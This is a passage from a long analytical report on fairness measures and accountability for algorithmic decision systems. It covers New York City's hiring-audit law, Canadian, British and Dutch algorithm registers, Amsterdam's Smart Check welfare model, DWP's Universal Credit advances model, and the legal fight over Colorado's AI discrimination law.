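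Business groups still oppose that right. *Committee of the Whole Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Legislative Proposals* (Tomkowitz, 2026) presents the US Chamber of Commerce's objections to a new package of city AI bills. The Chamber argues that adding private lawsuits to civil and possible criminal penalties would create too much legal risk, and it wants clear, objective standards before any enforcement. A pass mark would be such a standard, though employers and campaigners would probably disagree about where to set it.

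### What employers posted

In autumn 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for employers' audit reports and notices to candidates as a job seeker might, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) reports that they checked 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Among the 267 employers then advertising jobs in New York City, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

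The 95 per cent of employers without an audit may not all have broken the law. An employer might use no such tool, have decided that its tool was not covered, or be hiding a bad result. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they contacted employers, 23 of the 26 that replied said the law did not apply to them. The students did not submit applications, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. The sample also favoured employers that hire Cornell graduates.

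Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the posted audits were below 0.8. The tools may have been mostly fair by this measure, or employers may have withheld worse results. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market fall below 0.8, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Employers have a financial reason to withhold a poor result, because a fine for one continuing violation could reach $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could help a rejected applicant bring a discrimination case that costs far more.

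Gerchick and colleagues later collected all 116 audits they could find up to early November 2024. In 53 per cent of them, at least one ratio was below 0.8. This result is closer to the earlier one than it looks, because an audit can contain dozens of ratios and is counted even if only one is below 0.8.

Missing data may matter more than the published ratios. In 83 per cent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and the auditors left those people out of the calculation. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.9, but 40 more applicants did not state their sex. If all 40 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 140 and the ratio 0.64. If it selected all 40, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues made this calculation for the real audits and found that 70 per cent of the ratios could be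 below 0.8 in the worst case. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others, the figure was 28 per cent.

Some audits had little connection to real hiring. The rule allows "test data" when an employer has too few records, and 16 per cent of the audit reports used it. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random number function, so that audit does not measure how the tool treats people.

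### How the city enforced the law

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and published the results in December 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that city staff had reviewed 32 companies' posted audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 possible violations. They also made test calls to the city's complaints line, which misdirected 75 per cent of them.

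The 32 companies came from lists of employers that had already posted audits, so the review shows how closely the city read those audits but can't show how many employers had posted none. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department received very few complaints and rarely looked for violations on its own initiative, although the law allows it to. One test caller was told to complain to the employer.

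The department replied that there was no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined, however, to investigate all the possible violations, study why complaints were so rare, or set up a way to find violations without relying on complaints. Timko and Schmidt work for DCI, a consultancy that sells these audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.

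Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner, a larger budget and a research division able to handle complex data, and lists algorithmic decisions among the department's priorities. These changes do not alter the definition that lets employers decide whether they are covered.

### Assessments and registers for public bodies

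Governments have mostly chosen self-assessment and publication for their own systems. Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment has the clearest consequences. Since 2020, federal departments have had to complete this questionnaire before using a system to make or support administrative decisions, and they must publish the result. The answers produce a risk score that places the system on one of four levels. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. Higher levels also require outside review and fuller explanations to the people affected.

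A department can lower a system's risk score by reporting good safeguards. If it earns at least 80 per cent of the available points for safeguards, the questionnaire cuts the risk score by 15 per cent. This would reduce a score of 54 per cent to about 46 per cent, moving the system from the third level to the second, where a computer may decide alone. Because the department answers the questions itself, an optimistic answer about safeguards can remove the requirement for a human to be involved in the decision.

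The United Kingdom and the Netherlands rely more on registers. British departments publish transparency records that describe what a tool does, who is responsible for it, what data it uses and what risks they have identified. The Dutch national register, which opened in December 2022, holds similar entries from ministries, municipalities and other public bodies. Neither register requires an outside auditor or sets a limit on disparities.

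All three have had large gaps:

- **Canada:** In 2024 researchers at Western University listed about 300 automated tools in federal use, when the government had published about 20 assessments. Many of the tools may have fallen outside the rules.
- **United Kingdom:** Parliament's Public Accounts Committee reported that departments had published only 33 records by January 2025, almost a year after the government had made them compulsory for central departments.
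- **Netherlands:** In October 2024 the Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 central government organisations and found only 5 per cent of them in the register.

New York City's inventory of its agencies' tools has a similar weakness. According to City & State (2026), a second report by the State Comptroller found that agencies decide for themselves which tools to report and that risk assessments are partly voluntary.

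Article 27 of the EU's AI Act will require a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement covers most kinds of high-risk system when used by public bodies or private providers of public services, and systems that companies use to score people for credit or price life and health insurance. Before first using a system, these organisations must describe how they will use it, whom it may affect, the likely harms, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must send the results to a supervisory authority, but need not wait for its approval. Public authorities must also put a summary in an EU database, though the section for policing and migration systems is closed to the public.

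Article 27 does not require agencies to report error rates or selection rates by group. An agency could therefore name "discrimination against single mothers" as a risk and describe its complaints procedure without measuring whether the risk was real. The duty begins in December 2027 with the other rules for high-risk uses, so there is no evidence yet of how agencies will carry it out.

There is little evidence that any of these documents has changed a decision. Canada's levels can change how a department uses a system, but a published form does not show what the department would have done otherwise. Rotterdam suspended its welfare model after testing its results, and Sweden's social insurance agency dropped its model after a regulator began to investigate, but no register entry prompted either decision.

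### Do audits improve systems or only excuse them?

Critics of audits fear "audit washing", in which a weak test gives a harmful system a good reputation. Some evidence from New York supports this concern. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening was "not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit did not give the number of applicants in each group. An auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. Early news coverage also suggested that employers now had to prove their software was not racist or sexist, which the law has never required.

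The usual reply is that nobody can remedy a disparity without measuring it, and a Dutch case supports this. DUO, the agency that pays student grants, used a risk profile to decide which students to check for falsely claiming to live away from their parents. After journalists reported that most of the students accused of fraud had a migration background, investigators measured the disparity. The government apologised in 2024 and set aside €61 million to compensate students. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025), which describes one audit of the profile, notes that auditors often do not have to publish their reports, so other agencies cannot learn from them.

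But some remedies do not require measurement. A claimant can win an appeal because her file contains a mistake, and a legislature can ban the use of nationality in fraud scores without knowing the error rates. Measurement is essential when the complaint is about a pattern across a group, as in the first step of a disparate impact case. Even then, it helps only if someone has the power and a reason to act on the result. DUO's critics could turn to journalists, a parliament and a minister, while New York's job seekers have a document that the students often could not find and a complaints line that seldom worked.

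Local Law 144's faults therefore count against its design more than against auditing itself. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the rules leave auditors to decide how to get access to a tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to submit audits in a standard format to a public archive. Wright and colleagues want the law to cover any tool that scores or ranks job seekers, whatever weight the employer claims to give it. They also consider a minimum impact ratio, but admit that any figure would be arbitrary. Legislators could also protect employers from lawsuits based on the audits they publish. That would encourage honesty, but might deny compensation to people harmed by a tool.

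Wright and colleagues heard from an employer that had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, possibly because of the law. It is unknown whether its applicants benefited, because no law requires employers to publish impact ratios for human recruiters. Wright and colleagues recommend that employers report on human review too, so that candidates can tell whether asking for it would improve their chances.

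## Two public agencies choose a definition

Amsterdam and the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) each built a model to flag benefit applications for closer review. Each chose its own test of fairness and found disparities it could not dismiss. Amsterdam abandoned its model, while DWP kept using its model and promised to retrain it.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

When people applied for welfare in Amsterdam, city staff looked for mistakes and passed doubtful applications to an investigator. The investigator could demand bank statements, summon the applicant to a meeting or visit their home. The city wanted a model called Smart Check to take over the first screening. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that officials hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those they did investigate. They also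 wanted the model to avoid bias against vulnerable groups and to outperform human caseworkers.

Smart Check used 15 features of applicants' behaviour and circumstances. None directly recorded sex, race or another protected characteristic, though the designers knew that some might act as proxies. They chose an "explainable boosting machine", a type of model that adds up a separate contribution from each feature, so that staff could see which features raised a score. Anyone with a score above 0.56 went to an investigator.

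The city trained the model on past investigations, each labelled by whether the application had been "investigation-worthy". Officials admitted that this left room for subjective judgement, so the model could learn any prejudices the caseworkers had.

The training data also overrepresented suspicious cases. More than half of the applications in it deserved investigation, whereas the city's existing process flagged only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data exaggerates the risk of ordinary applicants. If new applications resemble the training data except that only 7 per cent deserve investigation, a score of 0.56 corresponds to a real risk of at most 9 per cent.

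### Four measures of the first model

Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants under the city's original model:

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch | Group worse off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate: flagged, out of all applicants | 34.58% | 53.04% | Non-Dutch |
| False discovery rate: wrongly flagged, out of those flagged | 39.60% | 33.33% | Dutch |
| False positive share: wrongly flagged, out of all applicants | 13.70% | 17.68% | Non-Dutch |
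| False positive rate: wrongly flagged, out of those with sound applications | 25.86% | 43.88% | Non-Dutch |

A Dutch applicant could complain that the city would investigate Dutch applicants on weaker evidence, since 40 per cent of the flags in that group were wrong. A non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong could complain that he was 1.7 times as likely to be flagged as a Dutch applicant in the same position.

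Both complaints can be true because the recorded base rates differed. Dividing the false positive share by the false positive rate gives the share of sound applications, which was 53 per cent among Dutch applicants and 40 per cent among non-Dutch ones. Caseworkers had therefore judged 47 per cent of Dutch applications and 60 per cent of non-Dutch ones worth investigating. Nobody can tell from these figures how much of that difference came from the caseworkers' prejudices.

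The city decided to equalise the false positive share because officials believed every group should bear a proportionate part of the burden of needless investigations. They rejected the false discovery rate because they thought it measured the model's efficiency and not its effect on vulnerable groups. This reasoning gives too little weight to the Dutch applicant's complaint, but it is reasonable for a system whose mistakes can send an inspector to someone's home.

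The false positive share is also easier to measure, because the city could calculate it by investigating only the applications that the model flagged. To calculate a false positive rate, it also had to know how many unflagged applications were sound.

Lighthouse Reports sometimes uses the name "False Positive Rate" when it describes the city's progress towards its goal, but that rate can lead to a different conclusion from the city's measure, the false positive share. If the city had cut the non-Dutch false positive share to 13.70 per cent, the same as the Dutch one, it would have met its own criterion. But only 40 per cent of non-Dutch applications were sound, so the false positive rate in that group would still have been 34 per cent, compared with 26 per cent for Dutch applicants. Non-Dutch applicants with sound applications would therefore have been about a third more likely to be investigated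 than their Dutch counterparts.

### Reweighting and the 2023 pilot

To test the model, the city ran it on applications made between April 2021 and March 2022. Staff then reinvestigated the ones it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Applicants without Dutch citizenship were 30 per cent more likely than Dutch citizens to be wrongly flagged, and those with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one.

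Human caseworkers were also biased. They were more likely to wrongly investigate women than men, and apparently less likely to wrongly investigate non-Dutch applicants than Dutch ones. Replacing them with the first model would have shifted much of the burden of wrongful investigations onto migrants.

The city tried to correct this by reweighting the training data to weaken the link between non-Western nationality and being investigation-worthy. Afterwards, Western and non-Western applicants had almost the same false positive share.

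Officials did not try to correct disparities by sex, age or parenthood. Full-time parents had already been more likely than other applicants to be wrongly flagged, and that gap grew. The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants, which the city had decided not to equalise, also grew.

From June to August 2023 the city used the reweighted model on all new applications, this time with real consequences. The disparities were now mostly reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22 per cent more likely than men. The model also failed at its main task, because it increased the number of investigations and they were hardly more likely than before to find a problem.

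The low threshold, which the city could have raised, probably explains the extra investigations. The reversal is harder to explain, but the correction may have worked for the old records and not for the people who applied that summer.

Chance could also explain the gap, depending on how many people the pilot covered. For example, if 400 women and 400 men applied and the model wrongly flagged 61 women and 50 men, the rate for women would be 22 per cent higher. A gap at least that large would arise about a quarter of the time even if both sexes had the same risk of being wrongly flagged. The city also had no human decisions from the same months to compare with the model's, because the model had completely replaced the old process.

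According to Lighthouse Reports, the city announced in late November 2023 that it would shelve the pilot. The organization's *The Limits of Ethical AI* dates the end of the whole project to autumn 2024, after growing political pressure. The city had spent hundreds of thousands of euros over five years.

### Was the trade-off guaranteed?

Lighthouse Reports calls the widening gap in false discovery rates "mathematically guaranteed". It argues that if two groups really differ in how often their applications deserve investigation, narrowing the gap in false positive rates will always widen the gap in false discovery rates, selection rates or both.

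The impossibility theorems do not go that far. They show that a realistic system cannot close all these gaps at once, but a developer may still be able to shrink one without enlarging another. Suppose Amsterdam had held a lottery among the non-Dutch applicants flagged by its first model, and had investigated only 59 of every 100:

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch, no lottery | Non-Dutch, with lottery |
|---|---|---|---|
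| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% | 31.3% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The gap in false positive rates disappears, and the gap in selection rates falls from 18 percentage points to 3. The gap in false discovery rates stays the same because the lottery exempts the same share of rightly and wrongly flagged people.

This would be a bad policy. The city would treat people differently because of their nationality, and would catch only about 35 per cent of the non-Dutch applications that deserved investigation, down from 59 per cent. But the example still disproves the claim that one of the other gaps must grow.

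Better predictions could also reduce several gaps without that drawback, as better income records did in the imaginary benefits office. Amsterdam exchanged one disparity for another, but it was reweighting a fairly inaccurate model.

### Advances of Universal Credit

Universal Credit is the UK's main benefit for working-age people with low incomes. New claimants can ask for an advance to cover their bills until the first regular payment, and they repay it later. DWP paid 1.4 million advances in 2024–25, worth £0.8 billion.

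Fraudsters soon exploited the online application system. The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, found about 100,000 suspected fraudulent advances over 18 months, worth roughly £100 million to £150 million. In 2021 the department introduced a model that scores each request before payment and refers high-risk requests to an employee, who reviews the evidence and approves or declines the advance. The employee does not see the score. The department also mixes in other requests for comparison, so the employee does not know whether the model flagged a particular request.

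DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), a fairness assessment covering April 2024 to March 2025, compares groups by "relative likelihood". This is the rate of an outcome in one group divided by the rate in a comparator group. The department uses the largest group as the comparator. If the model referred 30 of every 1,000 requests from one group and 20 of every 1,000 from the comparator, the relative likelihood of referral would be 1.5.

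The department calculates two such ratios. "Risking disparity" compares how often the model refers each group's requests, so it is a ratio of selection rates. "Outcome disparity" compares how often staff reject each group's referred requests. Predictive parity requires this ratio to be 1.

A ratio below 0.80 or above 1.25 counts as "notable". The lower limit comes from the four-fifths rule, and the upper limit (1 divided by 0.80) is the same limit with the groups swapped. The department also checks whether chance could explain each difference.

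The department compares how often the model refers people rather than how often it does not, so it can detect group differences in rare harms that the American rule can miss.

### Why the department tested only age

Universal Credit applicants can answer optional questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. The department analyses the answers only if at least 70 per cent of the relevant people have responded, because those who respond may differ from those who do not. Too few of the people the model referred had responded, so the department did not use these data. It could still work out everyone's age, because applicants must give their date of birth.

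The department added comparisons by nationality, by whether a claim came from a couple, and by whether the claimant reported an illness. It warned that these could not stand in for race, marriage or disability. For instance, an illness may not meet the legal definition of a disability.

The department's reasoning about nationality is doubtful. It writes that the Equality Act 2010 mentions nationality but does not make it a protected characteristic. The Act does not list nationality separately, but section 9 defines race to include it. Comparing UK and non-UK nationals is therefore relevant to race discrimination, though it does not show how the model treats British citizens of different ethnic groups.

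In *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, Trendall (2026) quotes Amnesty International's warning that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". The 70 per cent rule is statistically sensible, but it means the department has no evidence of racial bias partly because the department has not collected the data. The department could survey a sample of the people referred, or link their records to other data on ethnicity.

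### Two ratios that are supposed to agree

These are the results, with the department's own verdicts:

| Group | Compared with | Referred by the model | Rejected by staff once referred | Department's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24 | Aged 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 | Consistent |
| Aged 25–34 | Aged 35–44 | 1.13 | 1.22 | Consistent |
| Aged 45–54 | Aged 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 | Inconsistent |
| Aged 55–65 | Aged 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 | Inconsistent |
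| Aged 66 and over | Aged 35–44 | 49.24 | 0.23 | Inconsistent |
| Non-UK nationals | UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | Inconsistent |
| Couples | Single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 | Consistent |
| People reporting an illness | People reporting none | 0.37 | 0.55 | Consistent |

The figure of 49.24 is for people aged 66 and over, who made up 0.1 per cent of the data. They can get Universal Credit only in special cases, such as through a younger partner.

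The department treats the results as "good" when both ratios move in the same direction. If the model refers a group more often and staff also reject more of the referred requests, the department takes this as evidence that the model is finding more fraud where more fraud exists. If staff instead reject fewer of those requests, the department looks for a problem.

The rule works well in the case of claimants aged 55 to 65. The model referred them 2.8 times as often as those aged 35 to 44, but its referrals were only 58 per cent as likely to be right. It evidently referred too many of them, or was at least far less reliable for that group.

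The department contradicted itself about the result for non-UK nationals. The model referred them 2.27 times as often as UK nationals, and staff rejected nearly the same share of referred requests in both groups. The ratio of the two rejection rates was 0.97, and its difference from 1 was not statistically significant, so the model satisfied predictive parity as far as the data can show. The department still listed the result among the inconsistencies that warranted retraining. It called the two rejection rates equivalent in one paragraph and described the rate for non-UK nationals as reduced in another.

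Even a model that makes no mistakes could fail the rule, and the department would then have to investigate it. Suppose that 4 per cent of requests from one group and 2 per cent from another are fraudulent, and that the model refers exactly those requests. The first ratio is 2. The second is 1, because every referral is right in both groups.

The second ratio measures how often fraud occurs among the requests the model has selected, so it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of how common fraud is in each group. To find out whether referrals match the level of fraud, the department would have to compare the first ratio with the groups' fraud rates among all requests. It could estimate those rates by checking a large enough random sample of requests.

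A serious disparity can also be acceptable under the rule. The model referred couples slightly less often than single claimants, but its referrals of couples were only about a quarter as likely to be right. If staff rejected 20 per cent of the single claimants referred, they would have rejected about 5 per cent of the couples. The other 95 per cent of couples referred would have gone through a check although staff found no reason to refuse them. The department calls this a good outcome because both ratios are below 1.

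### Who decides that a request is fraudulent

The assessment counts a referral as correct if an employee declines the advance. Staff mistakes could therefore make the model look fairer than it is, as with the misread foreign documents in the imaginary benefits office.

Suppose the model refers 100 UK nationals, 20 of them fraudsters, and 100 non-UK nationals, 15 of them fraudsters. If staff reject all the fraudsters and also five honest non-UK nationals, the measured ratio is 1. The true ratio is 0.75, which would count as notable. Since the department also trains the model on past decisions about advances, such mistakes could teach it to refer more people like those five.

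Hiding the model's score from staff is a useful safeguard because it stops them from rejecting someone based on the score alone. They may still be suspicious of a foreign name or document for their own reasons.

The department points out that fraudsters lie about their circumstances, so they may make a false request look like it came from a non-UK national. High referral rates therefore do not show that real non-UK nationals commit more fraud. But honest applicants whose requests resemble the fraudulent ones still have to go through the extra check.

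Most people who face that check are probably honest. DWP estimates fraud and error in advances at no more than £60 million out of £800 million, or 7.5 per cent. It finds fraud 2.9 times as often among the requests the model refers as in its random sample. If fraud and error affect a similar share of requests as of money, at most about 22 per cent of the referrals are fraudulent.

The department argues that a wrong referral does little harm. When staff approve a referred request, the median delay is one day, which is much less intrusive than a home visit in Amsterdam. But the median does not show how long the slowest cases take, and people ask for advances because they need money quickly. NAO's *DWP begins to make headway tackling benefit fraud and error* adds that older claimants and non-UK nationals were more likely to have to find extra evidence. The auditors describe both groups as "over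 referred". That is clearly right for older claimants, whose referrals were less often correct, but whether it is right for non-UK nationals depends on the choice of measure.

### How the figures became public

The Public Law Project, a legal charity, had spent years asking the department how it tested its models. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee used the charity's evidence in a report concluding that the department had "not yet done enough to understand the impact of machine learning". According to the Public Law Project, the department then promised to publish its analyses of bias in its 2023–24 accounts. The charity welcomed this but objected that the department was already referring claimants and still refused to explain how it would decide whether a model was fair. Detailed results first appeared in July 2025.

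The Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned officials again that December. In a follow-up letter, *DWP Public Accounts Committee Hearing*, Peter Schofield (2025), the department's most senior civil servant, put the model's direct savings at less than £5 million over three years, from about 7,000 requests that staff had rejected. He credited the department's controls as a whole with preventing much more fraud, but said it had no formal programme of random checks to measure exactly how many requests were fraudulent.

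The department defends the remaining disparities partly by pointing to the model's benefits. These savings amount to at most about £1.7 million a year, or 0.2 per cent of the value of all advances. Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project told Trendall that the figure raised questions about whether the tool was proportionate. The department did not disclose what it had spent on the model. It replied that the model was three times better than a random check at identifying fraud risk, and that people always made the final decision.

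Later in December 2025 the department added the model to the national register of algorithms. In the entry, also titled *Universal Credit Advances Model*, the department withheld 17 items, including how often it uses the model and what data the model was trained on, because it said they could help criminals. Some secrecy is justified, since a fraudster who knew which details raised the score could change them. It is harder to see how knowing the number of requests scored would help anyone cheat. Selman also pointed out that people can appeal against secrecy under freedom of information law, but can't appeal when a department leaves something off the register.

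Big Brother Watch's *Secretive DWP Welfare Algorithms Put Millions’ Rights at Risk* goes further than the Public Law Project. The civil liberties group wants the government to stop using any tool with unexplained bias, and accuses the department of going to court to conceal details of the model's risks to personal data. It also treats nationality, relationship status and illness as stand-ins for ethnicity, marital status and disability, which the department disputes. A halt would protect people from an unexplained disparity, but Big Brother Watch would have to say what counts as an explanation, because the department might accept a higher fraud rate among some claimants as one and Big Brother Watch might not.

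### The position in 2026

In April Trendall reported that the department planned to publish an "effectiveness assessment" with details of the retraining. Schofield's office wrote to the Public Accounts Committee about this assessment on 10 July, and the committee published DWP's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary at the Department for Work and Pensions* (2026) on 3 September.

The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in the UK after Brexit, had meanwhile examined concerns about nationality. It closed the matter without further action in *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (August 2026). Officials had shown the IMA classified information that satisfied it that the model does not use nationality or anything similar as a risk factor.

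This is reassuring about direct discrimination, but it does not explain why the model referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Other details of a claim can act as proxies for nationality. The IMA was also satisfied that the department had effective safeguards, but others cannot examine the evidence it relied on.

In October an MP asked how many claims AI models had referred for investigation since 2023, how many of those referrals staff had upheld, and what the rates were for each protected characteristic. The answer, recorded in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), gave none of these figures. The department said it does not use such models to refer claims "directly for fraud investigation". This may be literally true, because the advances model, which is designed to predict fraud, sends loan requests to an employee for review. But the department had already published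 some of that model's results by age.

The department is now extending the approach to people who already receive Universal Credit. IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported in November that the department was testing a model to help choose which claims to review, with staff making all the decisions. These reviews can be more demanding than a check on an advance. One man told Big Brother Watch that requests for evidence had put him under "psychological strain".

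### Each agency's test applied to the other

Enough figures are public to compare the two models by the same standards, using Amsterdam's first version:

| | Amsterdam: non-Dutch compared with Dutch | DWP: non-UK compared with UK nationals |
|---|---|---|
| Relative likelihood of a flag | 1.53 | 2.27 |
| Relative likelihood that a flag is right | 1.10 | 0.97 |
| Relative false positive share | 1.29 | About 2.3 |
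| Equal false positive shares (Amsterdam's test) | Fails | Fails |
| Both ratios move the same way (DWP's test) | Passes | Fails |
| Flags about equally reliable, within 0.80 to 1.25 | Passes | Passes |

DWP did not publish the false positive share, but one can estimate the ratio between two groups. If flags are about equally reliable in both, a group that the model refers 2.27 times as often is also wrongly referred about 2.3 times as often.

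Amsterdam's officials rejected their first model as biased against migrants because it flagged non-Dutch applicants more often, and the city spent months trying to remove the disparity. Flags on non-Dutch applicants were also slightly more likely to be right, so the same result would have counted as a good outcome under DWP's rule.

Amsterdam began with the harm of a needless investigation and chose to measure how common that harm was in each group. DWP began with its duty to prevent fraud and borrowed its ratios from a Cabinet Office method for comparing outcomes between ethnic groups. Amsterdam's reasoning is easier to defend because it explains why the measure should matter to someone wrongly flagged, whereas DWP's rule mainly tests whether the department's suspicions look justified.

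Officials made the final choice in both cases. Amsterdam consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, but the council sharply criticised the project itself. Its members did not want the city to score them at all, so a better fairness measure could not resolve their objection.

Outsiders' access to data affected what the public learned more than it affected Amsterdam's decision to end the project, which was based on the city's own pilot. Data protection law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so Lighthouse Reports sent its tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned the totals. These covered eight demographic groupings, before and after reweighting, and showed growing disparities that the city's chosen measure had missed. But the journalists had to trust the officials' figures, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own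 earlier results.

In Britain, pressure from campaigners and MPs led the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) to disclose a set of ratios and promise to retrain the model. The ratios revealed the problem with couples, a result the department had classed as a success, but they weren't enough to calculate false positive rates. Like Amsterdam, DWP could let outsiders send it tests, and this wouldn't reveal the model's inputs to fraudsters. It would still need to collect better data on ethnicity before anyone could test the model for racial bias.

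## The US federal dispute over unequal outcomes and political neutrality

Amsterdam and Britain's Department for Work and Pensions both treated an unexplained gap between groups as a problem to investigate and, if possible, reduce. The US federal government now holds that a law pressing companies to reduce such gaps can itself cause discrimination. The disagreement rests on two principles, and American lawyers find support for both in the same guarantees of equal treatment.

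Anti-classification forbids treating people differently because of a trait such as race or sex, whichever group gains. Anti-subordination forbids practices that keep a disadvantaged group down, even if they look neutral, and its supporters may accept a remedy that takes race into account. The Supreme Court relied mainly on anti-classification in 2023, when it struck down race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. But in 2015 it had allowed disparate impact claims under the federal housing law, while warning against remedies that set racial quotas.

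Suppose a lender has two equally accurate models, neither of which uses race. From a pool of 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, the first would accept 600 white and 400 Black applicants, and the second 570 and 450. The lender measures the racial gap in acceptances under each model and picks the second because its gap is smaller.

On the anti-subordination view, the lender has found and removed a needless barrier. On the anti-classification view, measuring the gap is harmless because it changes nobody's treatment, but the choice of model is suspect, since at least 30 white applicants lose a loan they would have had and the lender preferred that result because of race. The lender could reply that nobody was entitled to the first model, and that the second applies the same rule to everyone. The Supreme Court has not decided whether, in a choice between models, only the rule must ignore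 race or the reason for choosing it must too. Separate cut-offs for each race would be an easier case, because they plainly classify people by race.

### Colorado's duty of care

Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed in May 2024, covered both unequal treatment and unequal effects. It defined algorithmic discrimination as "unlawful differential treatment or impact" that disfavours people because of a protected characteristic. The law required developers and deployers of high-risk systems to use reasonable care to protect consumers from known or reasonably foreseeable risks of such discrimination. A system was high-risk if it made, or was a substantial factor in making, important decisions about matters such as jobs, loans, housing or government services.

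Companies also had to write impact assessments and disclose risks of discrimination. Only the state's attorney general could enforce the law, with penalties of up to $20,000 per violation. Polis signed the law with "reservations", and legislators later postponed its start to 30 June 2026.

In April 2026 Elon Musk's company xAI, which makes the language model Grok, sued to block the law. The free-speech argument in xAI's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) runs roughly as follows:

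1. Grok's answers are xAI's speech.
2. The duty of care would force xAI to alter those answers.
3. The law condemns some differences in treatment but exempts efforts to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination", so it takes a side on a contested political question.
4. A state may not compel a speaker to express the state's views.

The first premise is weakest for decisions such as hiring, where the law mattered most. A score that leads an employer to reject someone is part of a hiring decision, and governments have long regulated hiring decisions even when employers carry them out in words. In 2006 the Supreme Court gave the example of an employer who must take down a "White Applicants Only" sign. The second premise is also open to doubt, because the law required care rather than any particular answer. Tech Policy Press' *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* notes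 that the law did not expressly require companies to embed ideological bias.

xAI has a better case about a general-purpose model. Businesses can use Grok to screen CVs, but the same model answers questions about history and politics, and a change made for the first purpose might affect the second. The duty to publish statements about discrimination risks also compels speech more directly than a rule about hiring does.

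The Justice Department (2026) joined the case on 24 April and based its argument on equal protection, the constitutional ban on states treating people unequally without sufficient reason. It argues that a system's results will inevitably differ between groups, and that companies that fear liability for those differences will adjust their systems until the numbers look better. In its court filing, quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*, the department wrote that "demographic calibration becomes the standard for compliance". In its view, the state would then be pushing companies to classify people by race. The department also objects that the diversity exemption openly permits discrimination.

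Colorado's defenders can answer that the definition covered only *unlawful* effects, so a company could keep a disparity it could justify. Many remedies also don't classify people by race. For example, a tenant-screening company that starts counting housing vouchers correctly helps every voucher holder, whatever their race. The statute also limited the exemption to systems used solely to widen a pool of applicants, customers or participants, and advertising a job more widely is different from choosing whom to hire by race.

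These answers leave one problem unresolved. Colorado's law required a company to act on a foreseeable risk before any court had ruled that a disparity was unlawful, and a cautious company might well aim for equal numbers across groups. If that incentive alone made the law unconstitutional, Title VII's disparate impact rule could be struck down too.

### The replacement law

No court has ruled on these arguments. Colorado agreed to a pause, and on 27 April a judge ordered the attorney general not to enforce the law until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's planned request for an injunction. The order also covered any replacement passed in the same session. In May the state replaced the law with *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), which takes effect on 1 January 2027.

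| | SB 24-205 | SB 26-189 |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic discrimination | Defined, with a duty of reasonable care to prevent it | No definition and no duty to prevent it |
| Company's own checks | Risk-management policy and impact assessments | Records that show compliance, kept for three years |
| What developers disclose | Risks of discrimination, to customers, the public and the attorney general | Intended uses, types of training data and known limitations, to customers |
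| After an adverse decision | Reasons, correction of data, and human review if technically feasible | Explanation within 30 days, correction of data, and human review if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to fix the problem |

The diversity exemption was removed along with the definition it qualified. Existing discrimination law still applies, and using an algorithm is not a defence. When someone wins a discrimination case over an automated decision, the court must divide the fault between the developer and the deployer. A contract cannot make one of them pay for the other's discrimination.

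The new law therefore helps individuals more than it helps anyone looking for a pattern across applicants. A woman rejected by the screening tool that rejects everyone with a long career break could learn that a tool influenced the decision and correct a wrong date on her record, but she could not correct the score itself. The law also would not require the employer to find out that the tool rejects far more women than men.

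The law covers decisions about public benefits but excludes "activities relating to technologies used for fraud prevention", which might exempt a benefits office's fraud score. It also excludes advertising, so it would not apply to a dispute like the one over Facebook's job advertisements.

### What each side wanted from the rules

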